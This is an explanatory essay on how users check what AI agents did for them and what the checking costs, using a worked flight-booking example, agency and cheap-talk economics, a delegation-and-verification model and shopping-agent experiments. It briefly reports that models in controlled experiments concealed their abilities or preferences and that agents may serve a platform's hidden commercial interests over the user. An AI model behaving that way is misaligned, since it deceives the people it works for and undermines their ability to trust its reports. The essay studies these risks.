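# Checking whether an AI agent did what its user wanted, and what the checking costs

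## What a user has to check after an agent acts

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next word) to take actions for a user through websites, tools or programs. People ask agents to choose products, book travel, negotiate and operate software. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an essay on what agents may do to markets, describes them as systems that "perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals", where a principal is the person or firm the agent works for.

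A user who asks a chatbot for advice can check it before acting, but a user who delegates the action to an agent has to check the result afterwards. If a chatbot recommends three flights, the user looks at them, chooses one and pays. If an agent books the flight, it has already chosen and paid by the time the user checks. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British consumer and competition regulator, describes this change in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) as a shift "from using tools to delegating outcomes". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation also hands over authority and responsibility. They sort tasks by, among other things, how hard the result is to verify, whether anyone can undo it, and how far success is a matter of taste. A flight is awkward to classify this way because anyone can verify that a ticket exists,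 but a cheap fare is often non-refundable, and whether the flight suits the traveller is partly a matter of taste.

### One booking, three checks

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest suitable flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 12 June, leaving after noon, with a cabin bag, for no more than £150. These details are the user's stated preferences. The booking site lists 40 offers. The agent then reports that it has booked a £118 flight with a large, well-known airline, leaving at 3.40 pm. The trip, the prices and the minutes given below are invented.

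A user who asked an agent to book a ticket can confirm the booking by finding the booking reference in the confirmation email, which takes one minute. This checks task completion, which means whether the agent carried out the requested action. The agent's closing message is not enough to show that it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

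To check whether the ticket meets the stated limits, the user compares its date, airports, departure time, price and baggage allowance with the request. This takes about five minutes, most of it spent finding the baggage allowance in the fare conditions. Everything the user needs is on the ticket or in their own message.

Preference match is whether the agent chose the option the user would have wanted among those available. To check whether the booked flight was the best of the 40 offers, the user has to go back to the site, because neither the receipt nor the request contains the other 39. The user then has to open each offer, add the baggage fee, and weigh price against time of day and airport. At a minute per offer, this takes about 40 minutes, roughly as long as booking by hand would have taken. Prices may also have changed since the agent searched, so the user may not see the same list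 the agent did.

Suppose the user does all this and finds a £109 flight on a small airline, leaving at 1.20 with a bag included, which they would gladly have taken. The ticket the agent booked exists and meets every stated limit, but it is still the wrong ticket. An agent can also fail a formal test while serving the user better. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in a flight-booking test. It failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the user.

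The minutes are one part of checking cost, which is the time, money, attention and expertise needed to find out whether the agent did well. A trajectory can reduce this cost. It is the full record of an agent's run, including its actions, the screens it saw and its final report, and it may preserve the 40 offers as they stood. But somebody still has to read it, and Shahidi and colleagues observe that people generally don't enjoy watching an agent compile price lists; they use it for the result. Some will accept a slightly worse decision in exchange for much less effort. That is a reasonable trade, but a user who never checks does not know how much worse the decision is.

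An automated judge can save the user from reading the agent's trajectory. The judge is a program, usually another language model, that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. It can also be wrong, and researchers describe its errors with two figures, the false positive rate and Cohen's kappa. For example, a careful person might pass 80 of 100 runs and fail the other 20. The judge might also pass 80, including 5 that the person failed. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 5 in 20, or 25%. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The judge and the person agree on 90 of the 100 runs, but two raters who each passed 80% at random would agree on 68 on average. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 0 is chance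 level and 1 is full agreement.

Users who don't check the AI's output can make two kinds of mistake. They may accept the output when it is wrong, as with the £118 ticket, which is called overreliance. They may also reject the AI or not use it when it would have done better, which is called underreliance. For example, a user might spend 40 minutes on the booking site and end up with a £130 flight.

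### How training leaves a model with default choices

An agent might pass over the £109 flight partly because the user never explained what "suitable" meant. When a request leaves something open, the model still has to choose, and the option it tends to pick is its default choice. A model can have such a tendency without anyone having programmed it deliberately.

Some of it comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from text. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) collects earlier research showing that models recall names in proportion to how often they appear in that text, and recall rare ones poorly. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, says that popular brands are overrepresented in the training text and may benefit from it. If so, an airline mentioned in thousands of travel articles would have an advantage over one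 that flies four routes and is rarely mentioned.

Developers then tune the model on ratings. In the classic arrangement people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model so that answers of the preferred kind become likelier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters bring in a habit of their own, a liking for familiar text. They write the rating of an answer y to a request x as

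r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability the model gave the answer before this tuning, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward typicality for its own sake. Across 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model supplied the probabilities.

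Tuning makes the model's probabilities proportional to π_ref^γ · exp(r_true/β), where π_ref is the original model's probability for an answer, β is the strength of the penalty for straying from that model, and γ = 1 + α/β. When several answers are equally good, the r_true term cancels and their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. For example, if the original model would have picked three equally good airlines 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and γ is 3, the tuned model would pick them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time, even if no rater had expressed a view about airlines. The paper's creative-writing tests cover jokes, poems and stories, so applying the result to purchases is an inference, though the algebra does not depend on the subject.

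The brand a model recommends by default can differ from the most famous one, and the ratings used to train the model can come from other models. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 categories of brand. The models most often gave Delta when asked to name an airline, but Singapore Airlines when asked to recommend one. In three pipelines whose developers publish the model after each stage, the recommended brand became more probable when the model learned which of two answers is better. Yet a search of 260,000 of the comparisons behind one pipeline found only three requests for advice where the preferred answer led with such a brand. Other language models had largely decided which answers counted as better. Parikh suspects that the taste comes from those models, but does not claim to have shown it.

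This may still fit the idea that tuning favours the familiar, though it seems to contradict it. Parikh's untuned models already leaned towards the recommended brand when a sentence was phrased as advice, so tuning could be strengthening what is typical of recommendations rather than what is famous. Either way, a traveller cannot work out an agent's default from which airline is best known.

Tuning can also amplify a skew in its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from survey questions that divide two groups, such as supporters of rival parties, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly became more lopsided than their data, while models that reasoned first stayed close to the data's proportions.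 *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models, which learn from ratings to score answers, may similarly turn slight skews in the ratings into strong ones.

Further tuning doesn't reliably remove a bias either. When Liu and colleagues tuned already biased models on a balanced set of comparisons, the models changed little. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), more preference data helped, but one type of reward model (another name for a preference model) still showed a difference inherited from pretraining after more than 630,000 comparisons. These experiments concern opinions and values, and none involved an agent spending money.

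### Why one purchase cannot explain itself

The £118 ticket has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have misread "after noon" as the middle of the afternoon and so ruled out the 1.20 departure. The request didn't define "suitable", so the agent may have defaulted to a famous airline as a safe choice. Or the agent may have served someone else's interest, for example if the booking site pays the agent's provider more when a customer flies with the large airline.

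The CMA distinguishes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" from the errors that even a faithful agent makes. In its example of a shopping agent, it lists hidden incentives separately from choices that do not reflect the consumer's preferences. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to steer an agent's choices. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom worked for Amazon at the time of writing, note that an agent supplied by the platform where the sale takes place may favour that platform's interests, and that providers may give agents away and make their money from advertising. The risk that an agent has its own agenda is more remote for now. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have none, but they cite controlled experiments in which models concealed their abilities or preferences.

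The remedy depends on which explanation is true. Plainer wording helps against misreading, and a more detailed request leaves less room for a default, but neither helps if the cause is a commission.

The ticket and receipt look the same in all three cases, so they cannot show which explanation is right. The large airline may also be the better choice, perhaps because it rebooks stranded passengers sooner, in which case nothing went wrong. *The Popular Get More Popular* argues that, in recommendations generally, a model's preference may reflect a superior product, and that an auditor has to separate this from bias. The trajectory can reveal some misreadings because it shows what the agent typed into a search form, such as "depart after 15:00", but it would not normally record what the airline pays the booking site.

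To separate the explanations, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest the same. The tester can swap the names of the two airlines and leave fares and times alone, much as that audit swaps real brand names for invented ones. If the choice follows the name, and nobody is paying for it to do so, the agent has a default. The tester can also move the £109 offer from thirty-first place to first. If the agent now takes it, that suggests a position effect, a change in an option's chance of being chosen caused only by its place on the page or list. Each variant needs many runs, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, so even three good bookings are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. A traveller with one trip to make and no control over the booking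 site cannot run any of these tests.

### What users cannot say and what agents misread

Even an agent with no default habits and no commercial sponsor would have to act on an incomplete request. Shahidi and colleagues name two limits on how well preferences pass from a person to an agent. Articulation limits arise because users cannot state everything they want fully or consistently. No user would rank every title on Netflix, for example. Synthesis limits arise when the agent misinterprets what the user did state, by making a faulty inference or inventing a fact, as in the "after noon" mistake. Articulation limits leave gaps in the request, and the agent's defaults fill them.

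*AcCoRD* (2026), a test in which agents shop for simulated users, includes several reasons people leave things out of a request. Some preferences are merely missing from the first request, and the agent can ask about them. Others are soft, as when a traveller would like a window seat but will accept an aisle seat. Some can't be met by any offer, such as a £40 direct flight on a Friday in June, so the traveller's second choice matters. Others appear only when something triggers them, as when the traveller sees a connection with a night in Madrid and realises they have a strong opinion about it.

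Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often have not formed a preference yet. Their example is a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (how far the tread stands out from the sole) and so cannot answer a question about it. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked each of them ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Nobody answered all ten unaided. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference in 85% of cases, and after a technical explanation they could in 75%. The sample was small and the shopping was imaginary, but the effect on agents in the paper's benchmark was large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences at the start. When simulated users had to form their preferences during the conversation, the model and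 the user together arrived at the right item 27.6% of the time.

Some of that loss occurs during checking. Saracay and colleagues point out that a buyer who has no view about width cannot reliably tell the ideal boots from similar ones, even when both are in the same list of recommendations. The 40-minute figure in the flight example is therefore for a user who knows what to look for. A traveller who does not realise that two airports serve one city, or that a self-arranged connection carries no protection if the first plane is late, can go through all 40 offers and still approve the wrong one.

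How much this matters depends on how many things the user cares about. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to know little more than how much of one the seller would give up for the other. A buyer may care about location, commute, schools, safety, size, layout, style, age, price and resale value, and small errors in reporting these preferences can compound. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple. Checking also takes more work when the user cares about more things. A seller with 40 bids has 80 facts to compare, while a buyer looking at 40 houses on those ten points has 400, some of which require a visit.

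## Theory: when checking is worth its cost

Four ideas from the economics of delegation are relevant to the traveller's problem, though all four assume an agent with interests of its own.

### The older economics of delegation

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of what delegation costs. It is about shareholders and the managers who run companies for them, but it defines agency more broadly, as one party (the principal) engaging another (the agent) to perform a service and handing over some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes make choices that suit the agent rather than the principal. Agency costs are the sum of three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent and on rules and budgets. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees, such as a promise to compensate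 the principal for a bad choice. Some divergence between the agent's choices and the principal's interests usually remains, and the residual loss is what that divergence costs the principal.

In the flight example, the 40 minutes of comparing offers are a monitoring cost, and the £9 the traveller overpaid is part of the residual loss. If the agent's provider promised to refund the difference whenever a customer found a cheaper suitable fare, that promise would be bonding. A sensible principal tries to minimise the sum of these costs, so she does not try to bring the residual loss down to zero. If the traveller values her time at £15 an hour, 40 minutes of checking costs her £10, which is more than the £9 she would recover.

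Her calculation assumes that she could find the mistake if she looked. For some services, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after using them. Economists call these credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of brake shoes that a garage replaces too early. The new ones work either way, so the driver cannot tell from driving whether the old ones were faulty. A bad outcome proves little either, because a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up can still start to hurt. An agent's choice of flight is partly a credence good, since neither a smooth journey nor a delay shows whether the agent chose well from the 40 offers.

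The traveller can still find out by going back to the booking site, but that takes effort. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed contracts for cases where one party knows what happened and the other must pay to verify it. His theory offers a reason why so much lending takes the form of simple debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum. If the borrower pays it, the lender doesn't need to know how the business did, so the lender pays for an audit only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

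The lender can skip the audit when the money arrives, because the payment is proof enough. But an agent's message that it has found the cheapest suitable flight doesn't prove that it has. A user who checks only the runs where the agent reports a problem will therefore miss the bad choices in runs it reports as successes.

Perhaps the traveller could ask the agent how good the flight is. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests differ. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) restates their model with numbers. A sender sees a state ω between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to ω, while the sender wants it to be ω + b, where b is the sender's bias.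 Let ω be how well the large airline's flight suits the traveller, and suppose a commission gives a human travel agent a bias of 0.12.

If the traveller believed precise reports, the travel agent would add 0.12 to each one. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and precise reports would stop meaning anything. Only coarse messages survive. The largest number of different messages that can carry meaning is

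N = −1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/b), rounded up

which here is 2. The travel agent can convey only whether ω is below or above 0.26. A traveller who hears "below" acts on 0.13, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" acts on 0.63. At exactly 0.26 the travel agent would like her to act on 0.38, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by switching messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, N falls to 1 and his report tells her nothing.

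### What changes when the agent is a language model

A language model earns no wage, does not get tired or bored, and has no savings from which to pay compensation. Jensen and Meckling's reason for expecting trouble, that both sides maximise their own utility, therefore does not directly apply. Residual loss can still arise without any conflict of interest, as when the default choices and misreadings described earlier leave the user with the wrong ticket. Jensen and Meckling also note that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, such as writing their paper together.

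The remedies apply less well to an AI agent than the diagnosis does. A user cannot offer the model a bonus or threaten to dismiss it, and a guarantee has to come from the company behind it. Audits are also much less effective. A mechanic who knows that somebody inspects one bill in ten has a reason to be honest about the other nine. But checking one of an agent's bookings does not improve the next one unless the user changes her instructions or the agent stores the correction. The error the check catches, or what the user learns about the agent, therefore has to justify the effort of checking.

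Cheap-talk theory also predicts the reports of language models poorly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the sender's place, told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias rather than a vague interval. With a bias of 0.12, the messages carried 82% of the information about the state, where the theory allows at most 18%. Asking a model to maximise its payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference. Reasoning models could often produce the vague messages the theory prescribes once a prompt told them how many intervals to use, so lack of ability does not explain the result.

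This helps a receiver who knows the bias, because she can subtract it, but a receiver who doesn't know it acts on a figure that is precise and wrong. The experiment also used an explicit numerical bias in an abstract game. A model that learned to favor a famous airline in training has no stated b to add, and neither the model writing the report nor the user reading it will necessarily account for that preference.

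There is still a wage in the picture, but it goes to the business that runs the agent. In Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, this business decides which language model does the work and how many tokens it may use (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill), and the customer sees neither decision. Billing by the token rewards the business for making easy tasks long, and it may also substitute a cheaper model on the quiet. Sreenivas and Larson study a contract that pays the business a share r of the value of the result. Quality rises with tokens and levels off at a ceiling M, and the business stops buying tokens when the next one costs more than its share of the improvement. With a single model available, that leaves quality at

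M · (1 − τ/r)

where τ is the share at which running the model starts to pay. The customer keeps 1 − r and does best by setting r = √τ. If τ is 0.04, she pays 20% and gets 80% of the best possible quality, and it would not pay her to close the gap. But the contract depends on her seeing how good each result is. The tests used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, which come with answer keys. A traveller has no answer key for flights, so she would have to check before she knew what to pay.

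### A model of delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a rational person responds to an AI system that is right some of the time, and leaves out the AI's motives. The model describes workers in institutions such as hospitals and law firms, who can hand a task to AI but stay responsible for the result. Applying it to a private user extends it beyond that setting. The mathematics of the user's choice stays the same, but the losses must be interpreted differently.

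The user makes two decisions. The first is d, the probability that she delegates the task, from 0 (she always does it herself) to 1 (she always hands it over). The other is s, her checking effort, also from 0 to 1, which matters only if she delegates. If the agent has made an error, she notices it with probability φ(s). Huang and colleagues use several forms for this detection chance, and in their main example it is

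φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where α is her skill at checking. A user with α = 1 catches a third of errors at effort 0.25, half at 0.5 and two-thirds at full effort, so each further bit of effort finds less than the one before. With α = 0.2, even full effort finds only 29%.

When she notices an error, she does the task again herself. Let p_w be the chance that she gets it right and p_a the chance that the agent does. The overall chance of success is then

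p = (1 − d) · p_w + d · p_a + d · (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

The terms stand for the three ways a task can end well: she does it correctly, the agent does it correctly, or the agent fails and she notices and repairs the failure. Her expected cost has a similar shape. If doing the task costs her C, checking costs s and the agent itself is free, she pays

cost = (1 − d) · C + d · [s + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · C]

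The last term is the cost of redoing the tasks in which the user caught an error. In the default example, success is worth 8 and failure is worth −6. The agent is right 65% of the time and the user 75%. Her payoff is 8p − 6(1 − p) − cost, or 14p − 6 − cost.

Subtracting her payoff from doing the task herself gives the gain from delegating it:

gain = K · φ(s) − s + C − 1.4, with K = 0.35 · (10.5 − C)

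The 1.4 is her expected loss from the agent being ten percentage points less reliable (14 × 0.10), and C is the work she saves. K is the value of being certain to catch any error. The agent errs 35% of the time, and repairing an error gives her a 75% chance of a success worth 14, for an expected value of 10.5, less the cost of doing the work.

Checking is worth starting if the first bit of effort returns more than it costs, which here means 2αK > 1. The best effort is then

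s = √(K/2α) − 1/(2α)

up to the maximum of 1. (The closed form for effort printed in the paper's appendix does not follow from its own detection function, whereas this one does.)

Her behaviour jumps because the gain from delegating a task does not depend on how many others she delegates. She should delegate every task of this kind if the gain is positive and none if it is negative, so d is always 0 or 1. For example, a user too unskilled for checking to be worthwhile does every task herself when the cost of doing it is 1.39 and delegates every task when it is 1.41, which lowers her success rate from 75% to 65%. Huang and colleagues show that the change is more gradual when delegation has its own cost that rises with d, such as the trouble of fitting an agent into part of her routine. With their cost of 0.1d², this user would delegate half her tasks at C = 1.5 and all of them once C reaches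 1.6.

### Two users, worked through

Suppose first that doing the task costs the user 2.5, perhaps because she hates booking sites. Her payoff from doing it herself is 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating without checking the result gives 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1, so she delegates whatever her skill. K is 2.8, and checking becomes worthwhile at α = 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Below that she checks nothing, and the success rate falls to 65%. With α = 1 she checks at effort 0.68, catches 58% of errors and raises the success rate to 80%, which is higher than she or the agent would achieve alone.

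Now suppose the task costs her only 1. Her payoff is 3.5 if she does it herself and 3.1 if she delegates without checking. She will therefore delegate only if checking adds at least 0.4 to her payoff, which requires a skill of about 0.35. Below that level she does not use the agent at all, and just above it she delegates everything and checks at an effort of about 0.75.

| Cost of doing it herself | Skill α | What she does | Checking effort | Success | Payoff | Payoff from doing it herself |
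|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.10 | delegates unchecked | 0 | 65% | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | delegates and checks | 0.49 | 71% | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | delegates and checks | 0.68 | 80% | 4.03 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | does it herself | none | 75% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | delegates and checks | 0.76 | 74% | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | delegates and checks | 0.79 | 81% | 4.35 | 3.50 |

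A user can check fairly hard and still succeed less often than she would working alone, as the user with α = 0.30 in the second row does. When the task costs 2.5, the user's success rate stays below 75% until α reaches about 0.47.

The cost of checking can therefore lead users to rely on the agent too much or too little. Suppose that cost halves, perhaps because an automated judge does some of the reading (though it would make errors of its own). A user with α = 0.15 who finds the task a chore had been delegating without checking. She now starts to check, and her success rate rises from 65% to 71%. A user with α = 0.3 who finds the task easy had been avoiding the agent. She now delegates and checks at full effort. Her success rate stays at 75%, but her total cost falls from 1 to 0.63.

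A more reliable agent can make results worse. Consider a user with a checking skill of 0.1 and a task that costs her 1. When the agent succeeds 65% of the time, she does the task herself and succeeds 75% of the time. If the agent's success rate rises to 70%, delegating without checking yields 3.8, compared with 3.5 for doing the task herself. She therefore switches to delegating, and her success rate falls to 70%.

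### Who bears the loss

She has gained by her own measure, and no user in the table gets a lower payoff than she would have had without the agent. Huang and colleagues find harm because they judge the result by the institution's payoff. The institution gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. Its payoff from the unskilled worker whose task costs 2.5 is 6.75 when she works alone and 4.9 when she delegates without checking, which is below the paper's pass mark of 6.4. An employer who can observe checking can reward it, and a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which this worker starts to check from 0.18 to 0.14.

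No institution is involved when a private traveller pays for her own ticket and misses her own connection. She may reasonably accept a drop to 65% to avoid spending an evening on a booking site. The institutional result applies again when she books for someone else, such as an employer or an elderly parent, who bears the failure but saves none of the effort.

Huang and colleagues also limit the time a user has for doing and checking tasks. They find that this limit leads some people who would otherwise have avoided the AI to give it their work without checking the results. These people don't have time to do the work themselves, and they check too poorly for checking to be worth the time.

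Two of the model's assumptions fit agents badly. One is that correcting an error costs no more than doing the task originally did. If the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, the user loses the fare too. Adding a cancellation loss of 5 to the case where the task costs 2.5 lowers K from 2.8 to 1.05 and raises the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.48. The same check keeps its full value if it is made before payment, which is a strong argument for having the agent stop and show its choice before it buys.

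The model also assumes that the user never rejects a correct result. Huang and colleagues fitted it to a clinician from a study of chest X-rays who had sometimes overruled a correct AI reading, so they left out those cases, 4.9% of the total. In the remaining 38, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, a difference of two cases. The clinician also took longer with the AI than without it, and they calculated a saving only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent on data entry. Huang and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration of how to fill in the parameters, and it is too small to support broader conclusions. Experiments are needed to test whether people weigh costs as the model assumes.

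### Spending a limited checking budget

A user with several delegated tasks, or one task and ten minutes, has to choose what to check. Economic reasoning suggests putting each minute where it prevents the largest expected loss. Take the three checks on the flight, with invented odds, and assume that each check finds the fault in time to fix it:

- If 2% of bookings do not exist and a replacement at the airport costs an extra £300, looking for the booking reference saves £6 on average for one minute's work.
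- If 10% of tickets break a stated limit and each breach costs £40, comparing the ticket with the request saves £4 in five minutes, or 80p a minute.
- If half of all tickets are £10 worse than the best offer, comparing all 40 offers saves £5 in 40 minutes, or about 12p a minute.

At £15 an hour, the traveller's time is worth 25p a minute. She should make the two quick checks and skip the full comparison, even though it would find a fault far more often than either quick check.

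The best way to divide effort between similar tasks depends on the shape of the detection curve. Suppose a user with α = 1 has an effort of 0.5 to spend on checking two bookings. If she spends it all on one, she has a 50% chance of catching an error there. If she splits it equally, she has a 33% chance in each, which is better overall. But some checks reveal little until the user has done some groundwork, such as learning how an airline's fare classes work. Huang and colleagues model this with the curve 1 − e^(−αs²), which starts out flat. With this curve, she has a 22% chance of catching an error if she spends all her effort on one booking, but only a 6% chance in each if she splits it, so she should check only one.

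When tasks differ in how well the agent does them, it makes sense to look hardest at the middle. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a rule for organisations that delegate many kinds of task to AI. Let σ be the share of the agent's outputs that are right before anyone corrects them. The amount of work to delegate under review is proportional to

σ · √(σ(1 − σ))

which peaks at σ = 0.75. Where the agent is nearly always right, reviewers find little. Where it is usually wrong, most of the work needs redoing anyway, and delegation makes little sense. The formula distributes delegated work, not minutes of checking, so it is only a rough guide for a reviewer's diary. It also ignores the stakes. An agent that pays invoices correctly 99% of the time may deserve more attention than one that picks acceptable socks 75% of the time. Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations.

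A simpler formula in the same paper gives the smallest share of outputs that someone has to review to reach a target:

minimum share = (target − σ) / ((1 − σ) · c)

where c is the fraction of errors that a review catches and corrects. If the agent is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviews fix 65% of errors, people have to review at least 85% of the outputs. Delegation saves little at that rate. The same formula applies to the user with α = 1 whose task costs 2.5. She catches 58% of errors and repairs three-quarters of those, so c is 0.43. To bring the agent's 65% up to the 75% she would manage alone, she has to check about two-thirds of its work at her usual effort. To reach 85% she would have to check 132% of it, so at that effort she cannot get there.

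### When the user does not know the error rate

All these calculations use the agent's error rate. Real users don't know that rate, which is a serious objection to using the model as advice. Huang and colleagues consider this problem in an extension where the agent's true success rate is still 65%, but the user acts on a belief about it that may be wrong.

Someone who believes the rate is 70% relies on the agent too much. If the task costs her 1 and her checking skill is 0.1, she delegates without checking and expects a payoff of 3.8. She actually gets 3.1, less than the 3.5 she would have got by doing the task herself. Someone who believes the rate is 60% relies on the agent too little. With the same skill and a task that costs 2, she does it herself for a payoff of 2.5, when delegating would have given her 3.1. Unlike the users in the table, both are worse off by their own reckoning, because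 of an error of only five percentage points.

A wrong belief about how often the agent is right does less harm to skilled checkers. A user with α = 1 and a task cost of 2.5 checks a little less if she wrongly believes the agent is right 70% of the time, and her success rate falls from 80% to 79%. Wrong beliefs do the most harm to people who check badly or not at all, and these people are also the least likely to discover the error.

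A user would struggle to learn the true success rate from experience. To estimate a 65% rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, she would need to check about 350 tasks without error. Few people book that many flights in a lifetime, and the agent's provider may replace the underlying model several times before she finishes.

Imperfect checks also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Azevedo calls one form of this problem masking, in which the agent is judged by its results after correction. In his example, an agent that is right 67% of the time appears to be right 90% of the time after a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors. He concludes that decisions about how far to trust an agent should rest on its record before correction. A private user who follows this advice has to count the errors she fixes, and her count will leave out any she doesn't notice.

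In the model of Huang and colleagues, the user's belief about the agent's error rate stays fixed. If she instead updates it from the errors she catches, their formulas show that she can end up not checking at all. Suppose the user with α = 1 whose task costs 2.5 starts with the correct belief that the agent errs 35% of the time. She catches 58% of the errors, so she sees errors in 20% of tasks. If she takes that for the true rate, checking looks less worthwhile and she puts less effort into it. In the next round of tasks she sees errors in 16%, and then in 13%. After six rounds the apparent rate is down to 4%, and she stops checking. Her success rate has fallen from 80% to 65%, although the agent still errs 35% of the time.

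This decline depends on her never hearing about the errors she missed. If her ticket does not exist, she finds out at the airport and corrects her belief, but nothing there shows her that the agent bought a £118 ticket when a better one cost £109.

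## Tests of what agents choose when the request leaves room

Researchers build test shops to find an agent's default choices, which a single user cannot see. They send the agent in hundreds of times, keeping the products the same but randomly changing their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Because the positions are random, a tendency to buy from the top of the page cannot come from the quality of the products. In a real shop, the top product may be there because it is good, so an agent that buys it could be choosing well.

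### Eight products on a page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a shop of this kind called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Its page shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four, all from one of eight categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to find, say, a good stapler for someone who has given no requirements, using its best judgement about a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. There are no other pages to open, so a poor choice cannot come from getting lost on the site. The main experiments ran in August and September 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the extended reasoning that some models can do before answering.

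These agents almost always chose correctly when exactly one of the eight products met the request. The requests were for a product within a budget, in pink, or from a named brand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of runs. These requests are easy, so the results don't show how well agents follow harder ones.

The next tests removed the instruction but still had a best answer, because the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. With a 1% discount, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest listing in 9.3% of runs and the older GPT-4o in 25.8%. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better listing in 28.7% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Newer models usually did better, but the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed the higher rating in only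 6.7% of runs, far fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. Models made fewer mistakes when the gap was wider. With a 10% discount, GPT-4.1 failed in 1.2% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. Such mistakes cost a buyer little, since 1% of a £118 ticket is £1.18, but a seller cannot count on a small price cut to make an agent choose its listing.

When the user states no preference among eight different products, there is no correct answer, and the models chose differently. Allouah and colleagues ran each model 1,000 times per category, changing only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch, a Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, chance would move a 45% share by only about three percentage points either way. Some stapler brands never sold. Two people who make the same request may therefore get different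 products because their agents run on different models.

### What a place in the top row is worth

To find out what moves the choice, Allouah and colleagues created 500 random versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews around their real values. They also gave random products a label reading "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 Remaining" (with the number varying from one to five). They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics, which gives each product on the page a score:

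V = position + labels + β_price · ln(price) + β_rating · rating + β_reviews · ln(reviews) + θ

Here θ stands for whatever else makes that particular product attractive, including its brand, title and picture. The chance that the agent picks product j is its share of the exponentiated scores:

P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_8)]

The odds of the agent picking one product over another therefore depend only on the difference between their scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. If the same product appeared twice, once in each row of the same column, the agent would pick the upper one exp(1.224), or about 3.4, times as often as the lower one.

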